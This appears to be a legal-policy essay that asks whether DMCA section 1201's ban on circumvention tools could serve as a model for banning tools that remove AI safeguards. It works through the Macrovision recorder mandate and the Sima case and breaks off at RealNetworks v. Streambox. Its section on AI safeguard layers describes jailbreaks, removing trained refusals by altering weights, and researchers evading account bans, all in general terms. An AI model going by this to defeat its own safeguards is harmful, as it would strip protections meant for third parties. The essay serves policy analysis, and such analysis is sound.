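# Banning tools that remove AI safeguards: what the record of DMCA section 1201 suggests

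## What section 1201 forbids and what counts as an AI safeguard

Section 1201 of title 17 of the United States Code, part of American copyright law, protects the technical locks on films, music, books and software. It forbids people to break some of those locks, or to make or sell tools for breaking them. Congress added the section in 1998 through the *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (DMCA), and it now has a record of 28 years.

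AI developers also build safeguards into their products. A chatbot's maker, for example, tries to stop it from helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and other people write prompts and programs that undo the protection. Some of those tools have hardly any other use. Section 1201 is an obvious place to look for evidence on whether the law can ban a tool because its purpose is to remove a safeguard, and whether such a ban works, because Congress wrote such a ban for copyright.

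### Locks, acts and tools

The statutory term for a lock is a "technological measure", and there are two kinds. An access control blocks access to a work until a person supplies a password, a key or something else that the copyright owner has authorised. A copy control leaves the work open to view but hinders copying, or another use that copyright law reserves to the owner, such as distribution or public performance. *Statement of Regan A. Smith* (Smith, 2020), testimony by the Copyright Office's general counsel to a Senate subcommittee, gives examples of both. The password system that keeps nonsubscribers out of a streaming service is an access control, while the code that stops the buyer of an e-book from copying its text is a copy control.

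Under *Title 17* of the U.S. Code, to circumvent a measure is to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" it. For access controls, the definition also includes descrambling and decrypting, and it covers only acts done without the copyright owner's authority. Congress enacted an act ban, which prohibits circumventing an access control, and two tool bans, which prohibit supplying tools for circumvention.

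| | Circumventing the measure oneself | Making, selling or providing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Forbidden since October 2000, section 1201(a)(1) | Forbidden since 28 October 1998, section 1201(a)(2) |
| Copy control | Not forbidden by section 1201 | Forbidden since 28 October 1998, section 1201(b)(1) |

The dates differ because Congress delayed only the act ban. The tool bans took effect when President Clinton signed the DMCA on 28 October 1998. The act ban took effect two years later so that officials could first work out who needed an exemption. In the meantime, a person could break an access control without violating section 1201, but nobody could lawfully sell that person a tool made for breaking it.

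The act ban does not cover copy controls. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the new law, *The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998* (1998), attributes this to fair use, the doctrine that lets people copy parts of a work without permission for purposes such as criticism or teaching. Because copying can be fair use, Congress did not want to punish someone merely for getting past a lock on copying. Fair use is no defence to gaining unauthorised access, so the act ban does apply to access controls. Smith cited another reason from a Senate report: people who defeat a copy control generally do so to copy, and ordinary copyright law already deals with the copying. Both explanations may be true. But the exemption does little for a teacher who may lawfully copy a film clip but cannot write software, because anyone who sells that teacher a purpose-built tool breaks the tool ban, whatever the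 teacher means to do with it.

The tool bans are broad. Nobody may "manufacture, import, offer to the public, provide, or otherwise traffic in" a banned technology, product, service, device or component. Giving a tool away counts as providing it, and breaking locks for other people counts as a service. Because manufacture is banned, the bans also cover someone who builds a tool and never sells it. They don't cover owning or using a tool, although using one on an access control falls under the act ban.

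Section 1201 sets no minimum strength for an access control. A measure "effectively controls access" if, in the ordinary course of its operation, people need information, a process or a treatment authorised by the copyright owner to reach the work. On a plain reading, this describes what the measure does when it works as intended, so even a fairly weak one can qualify. That matters for applying the same approach to AI, because AI safeguards don't stop every attempt to get around them.

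Section 1201(c)(3) also says that makers of electronics and computers need not design their products to respond to any particular protective measure. A manufacturer can therefore ignore a lock, as long as it does not supply anything covered by the tool bans. Congress made one exception, requiring analog video recorders to respond to the Macrovision copy-protection signal.

Section 1201 has also come to affect activities well outside what most people in 1998 would have called copyright. A computer program is a copyrighted work, so a lock on the program inside a machine can be an access control. Smith listed tractor repair and access to data in medical devices among the activities affected. Some critics therefore asked Congress to make circumvention unlawful only when it is linked to copyright infringement. The Copyright Office recommended against this in a 2017 study. It reasoned that a person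 who bypasses a streaming service's paywall may infringe no copyright, yet can harm the value of the work about as much as an infringer would.

### The three purpose tests

A tool does not fall under the ban merely because someone could break a lock with it. It has to meet at least one of three tests, which are the same for both tool bans apart from the kind of lock:

- The design test: someone designed or produced the tool primarily to circumvent a protective measure.
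- The commercial-use test: the tool has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use other than to circumvent".
- The marketing test: the seller markets the tool for use in circumventing, or a partner does so with the seller's knowledge.

The U.S. Code joins the three categories of banned devices with "or", and the Copyright Office's 1998 summary likewise describes banned devices as those that fall within "any one of" them. A tool with a substantial lawful market can therefore still fail the design test, and a tool built for an innocent purpose can fail the marketing test because of a single advertisement.

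None of the tests requires that circumvention be the tool's only purpose, so the law is broader than the ban on tools with no other use that people often describe. A tool "primarily" designed for circumvention can be banned even if it also has secondary purposes. A tool with "only limited" commercially significant uses besides circumvention can be banned even if those uses are lawful.

The tests also rest on different evidence. For the design test, a court would look at what the makers were trying to build, which might be clear from internal documents or from how the product works. The commercial-use test depends on what buyers do with the product, so the answer can change over the years as new uses appear. For the marketing test, the evidence is what the seller says about the product, so two shops could sell identical devices and only one of them would break the law.

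The tool bans extend to any "component, or part thereof". Suppose a company sells a video editor that has plenty of lawful uses but includes a function that decrypts locked discs. On the text alone, a court could judge that function by itself and disregard the lawful uses of the rest of the program, so bundling is a weaker defence than it seems.

Under the commercial-use test, a lawful use counts in the seller's favour if it is commercially significant. The statute does not define that phrase or say how much is "limited", so judges have had to decide case by case. A university group that studies locks with a free program has a real use for it, but perhaps not a commercial one. This is a small problem for tools sold in shops, but much software for testing AI models is free, and a new law that copied the phrase unchanged would leave it unclear whether lawful uses of that software count.

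### Exceptions and the three-yearly rulemaking

Congress wrote several permanent exceptions into section 1201, and most of them are narrower for tools than for acts. Government investigators and intelligence agencies are exempt from the whole section. People who reverse-engineer a program so that another program can work with it may break both access controls and copy controls, and may build tools to do so. Encryption researchers may develop tools for breaking access controls and share them with collaborators, if they obtained the work lawfully and first tried in good faith to get permission to break the lock. Security testers may also make and distribute tools for breaking access controls, but only for testing that the owner or operator of the computer has authorised. Neither of these two exceptions mentions the ban on tools for breaking copy controls. A library may break an access control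 to decide whether to buy a work, but the statute expressly denies it any right to make or supply a tool for doing so.

Congress could not list every lawful use in advance, so it added an exemption rulemaking that takes place every three years. Members of the public petition the Copyright Office to exempt a class of works, such as vehicle software for the purpose of repair. They have to show that the ban on the act of circumvention harms their ability to make noninfringing uses, or is likely to in the next three years. Supporters and opponents file evidence. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults the Department of Commerce and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. An exemption lapses after three years unless the Librarian adopts it again.

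According to Smith, the Office recommended two exemptions in the first round, in 2000, and by 2018 the exemptions covered fourteen types of use. Renewing an exemption used to take a lot of work even when nobody objected. In 2015 the American Foundation for the Blind went through three rounds of comments and sent two people to a hearing to keep an unopposed exemption for assistive technology in e-books. It later renewed the same exemption under a simplified procedure with a four-paragraph statement. For the current round, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) records 43 renewal petitions and the Register's intention to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The petition to renew that exemption drew meaningful opposition and will get a full review. The Office has sorted it and the requests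 for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, and the renewed exemptions will run from October 2027.

All of this applies only to the act ban. Under section 1201(a)(1)(E), nobody can use an exemption as a defence against any other part of the copyright title, including the tool bans. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current round, confirms that the statute gives no authority to exempt anyone from the tool bans. So a farmer may be allowed to break the lock on a tractor's software, while a company that sells the farmer a tool for doing so still breaks the law. A farmer who builds the tool at home is in much the same position as the company under the statute's text, because the ban also covers manufacture.

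Congress addressed a related gap by statute in 2014. The Librarian had allowed unlocking mobile phones, that is, removing the software restriction that ties a handset to one network, but it took legislation to settle who may do it. The statute lets another person unlock a phone at the owner's direction, so that an owner who lacks the skill can still benefit from the exemption.

### Lawsuits and penalties

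Enforcement is mostly private. Under section 1203, as enacted, any person injured by a violation may sue in federal district court. The court can order the violator to stop, impound devices while the case is pending and order them destroyed when it ends. It may not impose a prior restraint on speech or the press that the First Amendment protects. This limit has some practical effect when the "device" is published code.

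The injured party can claim either its actual losses and the violator's profits or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Congress set statutory damages at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer or performance of a service. If a court counted each unit separately, a seller of 10,000 unlawful devices would owe between $2 million and $25 million. The court may triple the award against a person who violates the law again within three years of a judgment, and may reduce it to nothing for a person who had no reason to know that the conduct was unlawful.

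Section 1204 imposes criminal penalties only on violators who acted willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum penalty is a $500,000 fine and five years in prison for a first offence, and a $1 million fine and ten years for a later one. Someone who posts a circumvention tool online for free, without seeking any gain, risks a civil suit but not prosecution under section 1204. That gap probably mattered less in 1998, when the typical tool was a box that somebody had to manufacture and ship, than it would for software today.

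### Three layers of AI safeguard

An AI safeguard is any technical measure meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful help. Who can remove a safeguard depends on where it is located.

The outermost layer is account and access checks. Most people use large AI models over the internet, and a model that runs on its provider's computers in this way is called a hosted model. The provider can require an account, ask for payment or proof of identity, keep some functions for approved customers and shut out people who misuse the service. These checks also catch well-meaning people. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* describes platforms that block or ban researchers who look for flaws, some of whom then open new accounts or disguise where they are connecting from. HackerOne has an interest in the issue, because it runs programmes that connect companies with outside security testers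 and had joined the effort to win legal protection for such research, but nothing in its description is surprising.

The next kind of safeguard is a filter around the hosted model. Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that scan what a user sends and what the main model produces. If a filter detects, say, instructions for making a nerve agent, it can stop the answer before the user sees it. The provider can tighten a filter in an afternoon without changing the main model.

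The innermost layer is the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which developers instill during part of its training. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers that together determine how it responds to any input. The tendency to refuse is spread through the same numbers that let the model write a letter or debug a program, so it is not separate from the model in the way that a password screen is separate from the film behind it.

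If the developer publishes the weights, the model becomes open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, run it and change it. The account checks disappear, because the user no longer needs the provider's service. A website may ask for a name or a signed licence before the download, but that check does not cover later copies. The provider's filters run on the provider's own computers, so they do not apply to downloaded copies. A developer can publish a filter with the model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch it on. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and anyone who has the weights can alter the numbers that produce those refusals.

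Two terms describe what people do to these safeguards, and for present purposes the results are enough to define them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give output its safeguards were meant to block. It leaves the model as it was, and the next user meets the same safeguards. Safety removal means changing the model's own parameters so that it no longer refuses. That produces an altered model, which its maker can copy and hand on like any other file. (In copyright law "jailbreaking" has an older and unrelated sense, the removal of a manufacturer's restrictions on what software a phone will run, and the Librarian has exempted it for mobile devices.)

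If a drafter extended section 1201 to AI safeguards, the account check would fit most easily because it closely resembles a streaming service's password. Removing safeguards from a downloaded model would fit worst, because the user already has complete access to the work, including all the model's weights, and the removal changes the work's behaviour.

### Whom the lock protects

The larger difference is who benefits. Congress wrote section 1201 for copyright owners. According to the Senate report that Smith quoted, owners "will hesitate to make their works readily available on the Internet" without assurance against massive piracy. The owner chooses the protection and bears the loss when somebody breaks it. The owner can also waive the protection, so bypassing an access control counts as circumvention only when it is done without the owner's authority.

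An AI safeguard mainly protects third parties, such as a hospital whose network an attacker wants to shut down, and the developer's permission to remove it does not protect them. Developers of open-weight models commonly license users to modify the models. If a new law borrowed section 1201's phrase about the owner's authority, a user who removed the refusals under such a licence might break no rule. A ban meant to protect third parties therefore could not treat the developer's consent as enough to make removal lawful.

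A ban on tools that remove AI safeguards would also need a different enforcer. A film studio can see a copying program on sale and has a strong reason to sue. A hospital that has been attacked may never learn which tool the attacker used, or that an AI model was involved, and the developer of a model whose refusals were removed may have lost no money. Private suits by "any person injured" would probably be rare, so a public authority would have to do most of the enforcement.

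Success also means something different for AI safeguards than for copyright. A studio gains when a ban makes copying troublesome enough that most customers pay, even if a minority find a way around it. A ban can reduce some AI misuse in the same way. If a tool for making sexual images of classmates is hard to find, fewer teenagers will use it. But safeguards against helping with a biological weapon are meant to stop the few people who would keep looking for a way around them.

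## Macrovision: the rule for video recorders and the case against Sima

Macrovision Corporation's copy protection is the only kind that section 1201 requires any product to respond to. It also led to a lawsuit in which a judge applied the three purpose tests to a consumer device with several functions. The protection is unusually weak in that it works only if the machine making the copy reacts to it.

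### A signal that spoils copies

An analog television picture travels as a series of horizontal lines, with a few extra lines between pictures that never appear on the screen. Macrovision put strong voltage pulses in those extra lines. Most televisions still show the film normally, but a video cassette recorder has an automatic gain control, a circuit that measures the strength of the incoming signal and adjusts the recording level to keep it steady. The pulses distort that measurement, so the circuit keeps making unnecessary corrections, and the copy swings between bright and dark so much that it is unwatchable. A companion technology, colorstripe, disturbs the part of the signal that sets the colours and leaves visible lines across the copy.

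On a prerecorded cassette, the pulses are part of the recording. A DVD carries only a short code that causes a chip in the player to add the pulses to the analog output. The pulses do not scramble the film, and a viewer needs no key to watch it. Many DVDs are also encrypted, but encryption is a separate system, and the player decrypts the film before adding the pulses.

Recorder makers had little reason of their own to cooperate, since they could build a gain control that the pulses did not disrupt. Many recorders ignored the signal when no law required them to respond, according to *Brief Amici Curiae of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (Band, 2006), which Jonathan Band, a Washington lawyer, wrote for nine technology, library and consumer groups. Macrovision had tried to solve this with licence terms that required recorders made or sold in the United States to respond, but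 those terms bound only the companies that signed them.

### The recorder mandate

Congress closed the gap with section 1201(k), the recorder mandate, which forbids anyone to make, import or sell certain analog recorders that do not "conform" to the gain-control technology. Most of the rule took effect on 28 April 2000, 18 months after enactment.

| Type of analog recorder | When it had to conform |
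|---|---|
| VHS recorder | From 28 April 2000 |
| 8mm camcorder | From 28 April 2000 |
| Beta recorder | Only after 1,000 had sold in the United States in one calendar year |
| 8mm recorder without a camera | Only after 20,000 had sold in the United States in one calendar year |
| Any other cassette recorder that records from an NTSC input, the American television format | From 28 April 2000 |

Under the U.S. Code, a recorder conforms if it either detects the technology and does not record, or makes a recording that plays back as "a meaningfully distorted or degraded display". A recorder whose gain control already reacted badly to the pulses met the second condition without any new parts, so for many manufacturers the mandate amounted to a ban on fixing that flaw.

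Congress also barred companies from redesigning a conforming VHS or 8mm model so that it no longer conformed. This ban applied from the day of enactment, to prevent a rush of such redesigns during the 18 months. The colorstripe rule was less strict. Companies whose VHS or 8mm recorders had never reacted to colorstripe could leave them unchanged, but companies whose recorders did react could not remove the reaction. Companies new to making these recorders had to include the reaction in their first model and all later ones.

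The rule does not apply to video that a camcorder records through its lens, to professional recorders, or to second-hand recorders that were lawful when new and have not since been modified in breach of the redesign rule. People could therefore keep or sell old recorders that did not respond to the pulses, so the mandate could take effect only as they replaced their machines.

In return, Congress limited how studios and broadcasters could use the signal. They could use it to stop copying from prerecorded cassettes and discs, and from programmes that a viewer selects and pays for individually. On a subscription channel they could use it only to stop copies of a copy, so a subscriber could still tape a film once. They could not use it to stop people from taping free broadcast television. A manufacturer that breaks the recorder rules is treated as having violated section 1201(b)(1), the ban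 on tools for defeating copy controls. For the purpose of damages, the statute treats a company that uses the signal where the law forbids it as having committed an "act of circumvention".

### How Congress came to require it

Film studios had wanted a rule like this for more than a decade. Jack Valenti, president of the Motion Picture Association of America, asked a Senate panel to require an anti-copying device in every recorder, at a cost of less than 15 cents a unit (*VCR Anti-Copying Device Urged*, Los Angeles Times, 1986). No such requirement existed when Congress took up the DMCA, and neither chamber's original bill contained one, as Representative Bob Goodlatte pointed out in the House debate on 12 October 1998. By then, the conference committee that reconciled the two bills had added the requirement.

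Senator Orrin Hatch (1998), who chaired the conference, told the Senate that an agreement between the film industry and the makers of consumer electronics was "the basis for the new section 1201(k)". He put into the record a letter from William Krepick, Macrovision's president, listing commitments that Krepick said the company would not have made without the legislation. Makers of the recorders covered by the mandate would get royalty-free licences to use Macrovision's technology in connection with prerecorded films. Makers of other devices would pay modest fees or royalties on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Macrovision would drop the contract clauses that the statute made redundant, and it would change its technology only with the agreement of the industries concerned. It would also join a forum where electronics, computer and film companies could deal with any picture faults that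 the signal caused on ordinary televisions.

Senator Ernest Hollings later contrasted this history with the 1962 law that required television sets to receive every channel. In his opening statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-1154*, he credited the government with taking the lead in 1962, whereas on Macrovision the industries agreed first. This difference probably explains much of why section 1201(k) was workable. The companies that had to comply had helped settle the terms, the technology was already on the market, and the main rights holder had promised not to charge recorder makers for it.

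The mandate also changed the meaning of section 1201(c)(3), which lets electronics makers ignore a protective measure as long as their product does not "otherwise" fall within the tool bans. Senator John Ashcroft, who wrote the original amendment, told the U.S. Congress on 8 October 1998 that some people had feared this condition was circular, because it could be read to mean that manufacturers need not respond to a measure unless failing to respond makes the product a banned tool. The House Commerce Committee had deleted the condition for that reason. The conference committee restored it, and Ashcroft argued that it now made sense because it referred to a "single, very limited, and carefully defined mandate" for analog recorders. Representative Scott Klug gave the same reading in the House.

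That reading fits the text, since a breach of section 1201(k) counts as a breach of the tool ban. But the condition mentions both tool bans without limiting itself to recorders, so a judge could also apply it to a different device that removes the signal, as one did in 2006.

Several members did not want the mandate treated as a model. In the Senate debate, Hatch and Senator Patrick Leahy both said that it applied only to analog recorders and set no precedent for computers or software. Leahy argued that technology develops best in response to the market. Goodlatte agreed and warned regulators against setting standards for a technology that changes much faster than their rules, but he acknowledged that Congress might one day have to consider protection for digital films. Representative Tom Bliley (1998), chairman of the House Commerce Committee, noted for the record the "very limited scope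 of the device provisions". These statements don't bind a later Congress, but anyone who cites section 1201(k) as a precedent for AI should know that its sponsors rejected that use in advance.

### The mistaken dates

The statute contains no ban specific to devices that defeat Macrovision. Some encyclopedia accounts describe such a ban and date it to 26 October 2001, and they date the rule for recorders to 26 April 2002. Neither date appears in the statute.

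The general tool bans cover such devices, and they took effect when the Act was enacted on 28 October 1998. Section 105 of the Act put this part of the law into force on enactment unless another provision set a different date, and none did for the tool bans. The recorder mandate took effect 18 months after enactment, in April 2000. The error of two years might have come from counting the 18 months from October 2000, when the act ban took effect, but that is a guess and does not explain the 2001 date.

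The belief in a special ban may come partly from Macrovision's own publicity. In a press release that DVD Review published as *Macrovision copy protection to become industry standard* (1998), the company announced that the Act would make it a crime to produce or distribute "devices designed to circumvent Macrovision's technology". This fairly described how the general ban might apply to Macrovision's product if the seller acted willfully and for gain, but a reader could easily think the statute itself singled out such devices. Macrovision also acknowledged in the release that selling "black boxes", devices whose sole purpose was to defeat copy protection, had been legal until then.

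Comparing the market before and after October 2001 would not show whether the law worked, because the same ban applied in both periods.

### Macrovision sues Sima

Sima Products, a Pennsylvania company, sold boxes that sat between a DVD player and a recorder. They took in the player's analog signal and put out one without Macrovision's pulses. Macrovision sued Sima in federal court in New York on 14 June 2005. It relied on the DMCA and on its own patents, which covered methods of defeating copy protection as well as the protection itself.

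Judge Richard Owen (2006), in *Macrovision v. Sima Products Corp*, described seven Sima models, most of them sold as CopyThis! or GoDVD, which had been on the market in their current form since 2003. Customers could use them to copy a DVD to tape or another recording device. Sima said people bought them mainly to back up films they owned or move films from tape to disc, and also to transfer home videos. Several models could also adjust colour, turn a picture black and white, or convert between American and European television formats.

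A single chip in each box, often one made by Philips, removed the pulses. Macrovision pointed out that Philips also made a chip, under licence from Macrovision, that detected the pulses and left them in place. Sima did not dispute that the boxes could use that chip.

On 20 April 2006 the judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending, and found that Sima had failed all three purpose tests. On design, he was not persuaded that the boxes had any primary purpose other than circumvention. On commercial use, he reasoned that the boxes' other features did not depend on removing the pulses, since Sima had not argued that the licensed chip would stop the boxes from adjusting colour or copying home videos. He therefore concluded that the boxes had only limited commercially significant uses besides circumvention. The marketing test was the easiest to decide, because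 Sima's website promoted the boxes' ability to get around copy protection on copyrighted films.

Sima's fair use defence also failed. Owen followed the appeals court's decision in *Corley*, an earlier case about DVD software, and held that the statute gives sellers of banned devices no such defence. He added that he knew of no authority for treating a backup copy as fair use. The copies were no better than an ordinary VHS tape and took as long to make as the film took to play, but this did not help Sima because they were still usable.

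The judge then compared the harm to each company. Macrovision's whole business rested on its ability to prevent copying, and a loss of customers' confidence would be hard to quantify, while Sima's lost sales would be easy to count. He therefore made the injunction conditional on Macrovision posting a $100,000 bond, from which Sima could recover if the injunction proved to have been wrongly granted. Sima objected that Macrovision had waited too long to claim an emergency and had known about an earlier version of one box since 1996. Macrovision replied that it had learned of the disputed products only around August 2004, had written to Sima, and had then spent months suing other companies, including 321 Studios. The judge found the delay reasonable.

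The injunction covered the seven models and any other Sima product that unlawfully circumvented Macrovision's technology. Sima's chief executive, Ilana Diamond, told *TWICE*, a consumer-electronics trade paper, that the products did not violate the Act and that the decision prevented people from making full use of films they had legally obtained.

### The wrong subsection

Sima asked Judge Owen to reconsider. In his second order, also titled *Macrovision v. Sima Products Corp* and dated 26 May 2006, Owen acknowledged that he had wrongly based the injunction on section 1201(a)(2), which bans tools for defeating access controls. Macrovision's signal is not an access control, because viewers can watch the film without supplying a key or going through any other authorised process. The correct provision was section 1201(b)(1), which covers tools for defeating copy controls. The three purpose tests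 are almost identical in the two provisions, so the injunction stood.

The correction still mattered to Sima's customers. Section 1201's ban on the act of circumvention does not cover copy controls, so a person who used a CopyThis! box at home did not violate that section, though the copy may still have infringed copyright.

Sima also argued that the signal did not "effectively" protect a copyright owner's right. The judge answered that the signal hinders videotape copying in ordinary operation, which is enough under the statute. He then asked why Sima would need to make circumvention devices if the technology were not effective. That argument has some force for this product, but it is too broad as a general test, because any measure that someone had bothered to defeat would count as effective, even one that was very easy to bypass. A court that applied this reasoning to AI safeguards would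 not need to ask how often a filter or a trained refusal works, and could treat the sale of a tool for defeating the safeguard as evidence that it works.

### When extra functions don't count

The part of the Sima case most useful to an AI law is the reasoning about extra functions. The test is which lawful uses a product would lose if the seller removed its ability to circumvent. Sima's boxes seemed to lose none. Their colour controls would still have worked and people could still have copied home videos, so the judge could learn nothing from those uses about why the boxes could remove the pulses.

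This is a sensible rule against bundling, because otherwise a seller could protect almost any circumvention device by adding a clock. But it counts only uses that would survive without the circumvention, so it can overlook lawful uses that depend on circumvention. Sima's boxes had at least one such use that the judge did not discuss. According to Band, Macrovision conceded on appeal that its signal spoiled the picture on some television sets even when nobody was copying anything, and removing the pulses fixed that. Congress had foreseen the problem. Ashcroft told Congress that under the conference report, manufacturers who adjusted a product solely to fix such faults would not violate section 1201. Given its website, Sima would have struggled to show that this was its sole purpose, but a competitor that advertised its box only for clearing up the picture would have had a better case.

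Copying home videos may also have been harder to separate from bypassing Macrovision than it looked. Some DVD recorders wrongly detected Macrovision's pulses in the unsteady signal from a worn tape and would not copy it. If the licensed chip had the same fault, a family copying an old wedding tape would have needed the unlicensed one. Sima did not raise this, and the judge could rule only on what the parties had put before him.

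Relying on a substitute chip also raises a difficulty under section 1201(c)(3), which protects a manufacturer's "selection of parts and components". Sima's choice of one Philips chip over another was such a selection. The Consumer Electronics Association, to which Sima belonged, made a version of this objection eight days after the injunction. Its *CEA Assails Court Decision against Sima Products* (2006) argued that the clause kept passive signals like Macrovision's out of the Act. Under the statute, however, the protection lapses if the product is a banned tool for some other reason, which brings back the circularity that had worried the House Commerce Committee. The substitute also existed only because Macrovision had licensed it. If a plaintiff can show that a device is unlawful by pointing to a part made under its own licence, the plaintiff's licensing policy helps determine which rival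 designs are legal.

This reasoning would work well for AI tools if the seller could leave out the part that circumvents safeguards. For example, a program for managing chatbot conversations might include a library of jailbreaks, but it would still manage conversations without the library. The reasoning would work badly for software that retrains a model. The function that teaches a model Welsh or tax law can also weaken its refusals, and nobody sells an equivalent of the licensed Philips chip, which here would be a retraining program that reliably teaches new subjects but cannot weaken refusals. The reasoning would also work badly for software that tests safeguards, because the tests need working attacks, and removing the attacks would also remove the lawful use.

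### The arguments on appeal

Sima appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, and the nine groups filed their brief in its support on 14 August 2006. Sima belonged to two of them, and its president sat on a board at one, so the brief was not disinterested. But it described how the technology worked, which the judge's orders had barely done. A Sima box converted the player's analog signal to digital form. The pulses disappeared in that conversion and were still absent when the box converted the picture back to analog. On this account, the pulses were lost as a by-product of digitizing the picture, and Sima had built nothing to detect them.

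Band first argued that the pulses were not a measure that "effectively protects" a copyright owner's right, because they do not stop a recorder from copying, and even a spoiled recording is a copy. This is his weakest argument, because the statute covers a measure that "prevents, restricts, or otherwise limits", and making copies too unpleasant to watch surely limits copying.

He had more support in the distinction between active and passive measures. An active measure such as encryption keeps a film unreadable whatever the device does. Macrovision's pulses are passive and affect only recorders that are susceptible to them, and recorders remained susceptible because section 1201(k) prevented manufacturers from fixing this. If every passive mark counted as a protective measure, device makers would have to build devices that responded to all of them, including any that conflicted. The United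 States had also written the freedom not to respond into seven trade agreements. Congress was then debating whether to let regulators require television receivers to respond to a "broadcast flag", a mark that would limit the retransmission of digital programmes. That debate would have been pointless if the DMCA already required devices to respond to such marks.

The legislative history gave some support to this. Representative Cliff Stearns told the House that the Commerce Committee's report described the covered measures as based on encryption, scrambling, authentication or something else that needs a "key" from the copyright owner. Macrovision's pulses need no key. But the heading of section 1201(k) refers to "certain technological measures", and the technologies that subsection regulates are Macrovision's. By the time Sima launched its boxes in 2003, Congress had also made reacting to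 the pulses part of a new VHS recorder's ordinary operation, so it was hard to call the reaction an accident of design.

Another argument was that the pulses did nothing to prevent digital copying. In a 2004 case about printer software, an appeals court had held that a lock on the back door does not control access to a house whose front door has no lock. Band applied this to copying, arguing that a consumer could buy a digital recorder at the same shop and copy the same film, so Macrovision blocked only one of two ways to copy it. Even if the back-door lock counted as effective, he continued, a person who walks in through the front door has not circumvented it. He compared expecting Sima to install the licensed chip to making the visitor fit a lock to the front door.

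The analogy to an unlocked front door suits a customer whose digital recorder would have ignored the pulses anyway, but some DVD recorders detected them and refused to record, although section 1201(k) did not require them to. The analogy is also less convincing where the customer sent the box's output to a VHS recorder, which would have reacted to the pulses if the box had not taken them out. Taking them out in that case is close to the ordinary meaning of removing a measure. The design of the box was the same whichever recorder the customer used, so the outcome might have depended on which use was more common, and the orders contain no evidence about that.

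The brief's last example was photocopying. Bound books are awkward to copy, and libraries had begun to use scanners that turned the pages automatically. The brief argued that, on the judge's reading, the binding would be a technological measure and the scanner a banned tool. A court could probably have avoided that result by noting that publishers bind books to hold the pages together, but the statutory definition depends on what a measure does in ordinary operation and does not mention its purpose. A drafter who wanted to protect AI safeguards would do better to include purpose, because a chatbot's limited memory and high price also make some misuse harder, though neither is there for safety.

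### What the settlement left open

Sima and Macrovision settled before the appeals court ruled. The EFF, the digital-rights group that had joined the brief, regretted that this left open whether Macrovision's analog signals qualify for protection under the DMCA. The settlement also left open whether a device that loses a signal while converting a picture has circumvented it, and whether a judge may disregard every function the device could still perform without the circumvention. The patent claims, which the judge had put aside, remained undecided.

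The case is weak authority for any rule about dual-use tools. A preliminary injunction rests on a judgment about who will probably win, and other courts don't have to follow an unreported decision by a district judge. Much of the reasoning also depended on what Sima failed to argue. The case better supports the narrower claim that a court can apply the three purpose tests quickly when the seller is identifiable, has a warehouse and advertises the forbidden use on its website. Macrovision got its order about ten months after suing and five months after asking for it. But the boxes had been on sale since 2003, and the orders contain no figures on whether fewer people copied films once the boxes were gone.

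Macrovision sued to protect its business as a seller of copy protection, and it did not have to wait for a film studio to complain. Companies that sell filters and other safeguards to AI developers might have a similar reason to sue the makers of tools that defeat their products. Such suits would not help with refusals that a developer trained into its own model before giving the model away.

### What an AI recorder mandate would require

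The rule for video recorders went further than a ban on tools, because it required manufacturers to make their own products respond to someone else's copy protection. A similar rule for AI would have to specify which product must respond, and that would depend on where the model runs.

For a hosted model, the duty would fall on the provider, which controls both the model and its filters. A law could require the provider to run filters against specified harms and, like the redesign rule of 1998, forbid it to weaken them in later versions. The law would apply to fairly few companies, which regulators can find. But this would be an ordinary safety duty that drew little from section 1201(k), because it wouldn't require anyone else's equipment to work with the filters.

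Open-weight models are closer to the video recorder. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave its filter off, so a true counterpart to the recorder rule would bind the makers of the software that runs such models, and perhaps the companies that rent out computers to run them. Their products would have to recognise a protected model and either keep its filter on or refuse to run it. They would also have to recognise a model whose refusals someone had removed. A mark stored with the weights would be a poor way to do this, because anyone able to change the weights could probably delete the mark.

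The conditions that made the 1998 rule manageable are mostly missing for AI safeguards. Congress could define the copy-control technology by its commonly understood meaning on the day of enactment, and the pulses did not need to change much afterwards. A filter for AI models needs frequent revision, so a statute could not fix its design in the same way. The statute could instead specify a result, as section 1201(k) also does with the "meaningfully distorted" recording, but then somebody would have to test whether each program achieved it.

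A law protecting AI filters would also need a counterpart to the limits on encoding. Studios could not use Macrovision's signal to stop people from taping free television. A developer with a legally protected filter might be tempted to block requests that aren't dangerous, such as questions about its own conduct or requests for help building a rival product. The law would have to list the harms for which a developer could require other companies' software to respond. It would also need an exemption like the one for professional recorders, so that researchers could run a model with its filter off.

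Enforcement would also be harder. Factories made video recorders, and owners needed tools and some skill to change them. Volunteers write much of the software that runs open-weight models and publish its source code, so a user could delete the required check and post the altered program for others to use. The mandate would then depend on a tool ban to deal with the altered copies.

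## What courts have held about circumvention tools

The Sima case settled before an appeals court ruled, but judges have applied section 1201 to many other products, including DVD copiers, printer chips and garage-door remotes. Their decisions bear on four questions that a ban on tools for removing AI safeguards would also raise. What counts as a banned tool? How well does a safeguard have to work before the law protects it? Must the tool lead to a further wrong, such as copyright infringement? And does the First Amendment allow a ban on publishing code?

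### Products that mix lawful and unlawful functions

RealNetworks sued a software company called Streambox on 21 December 1999, when the tool bans were less than 14 months old. Most websites with streaming music or video then used RealNetworks' format. RealNetworks obtained a temporary order two days after suing. In *RealNetworks, Inc. v. Streambox, Inc.* (2000), a federal judge in Washington State then decided whether to keep Streambox's products off the market until trial, and she treated two of them very differently.

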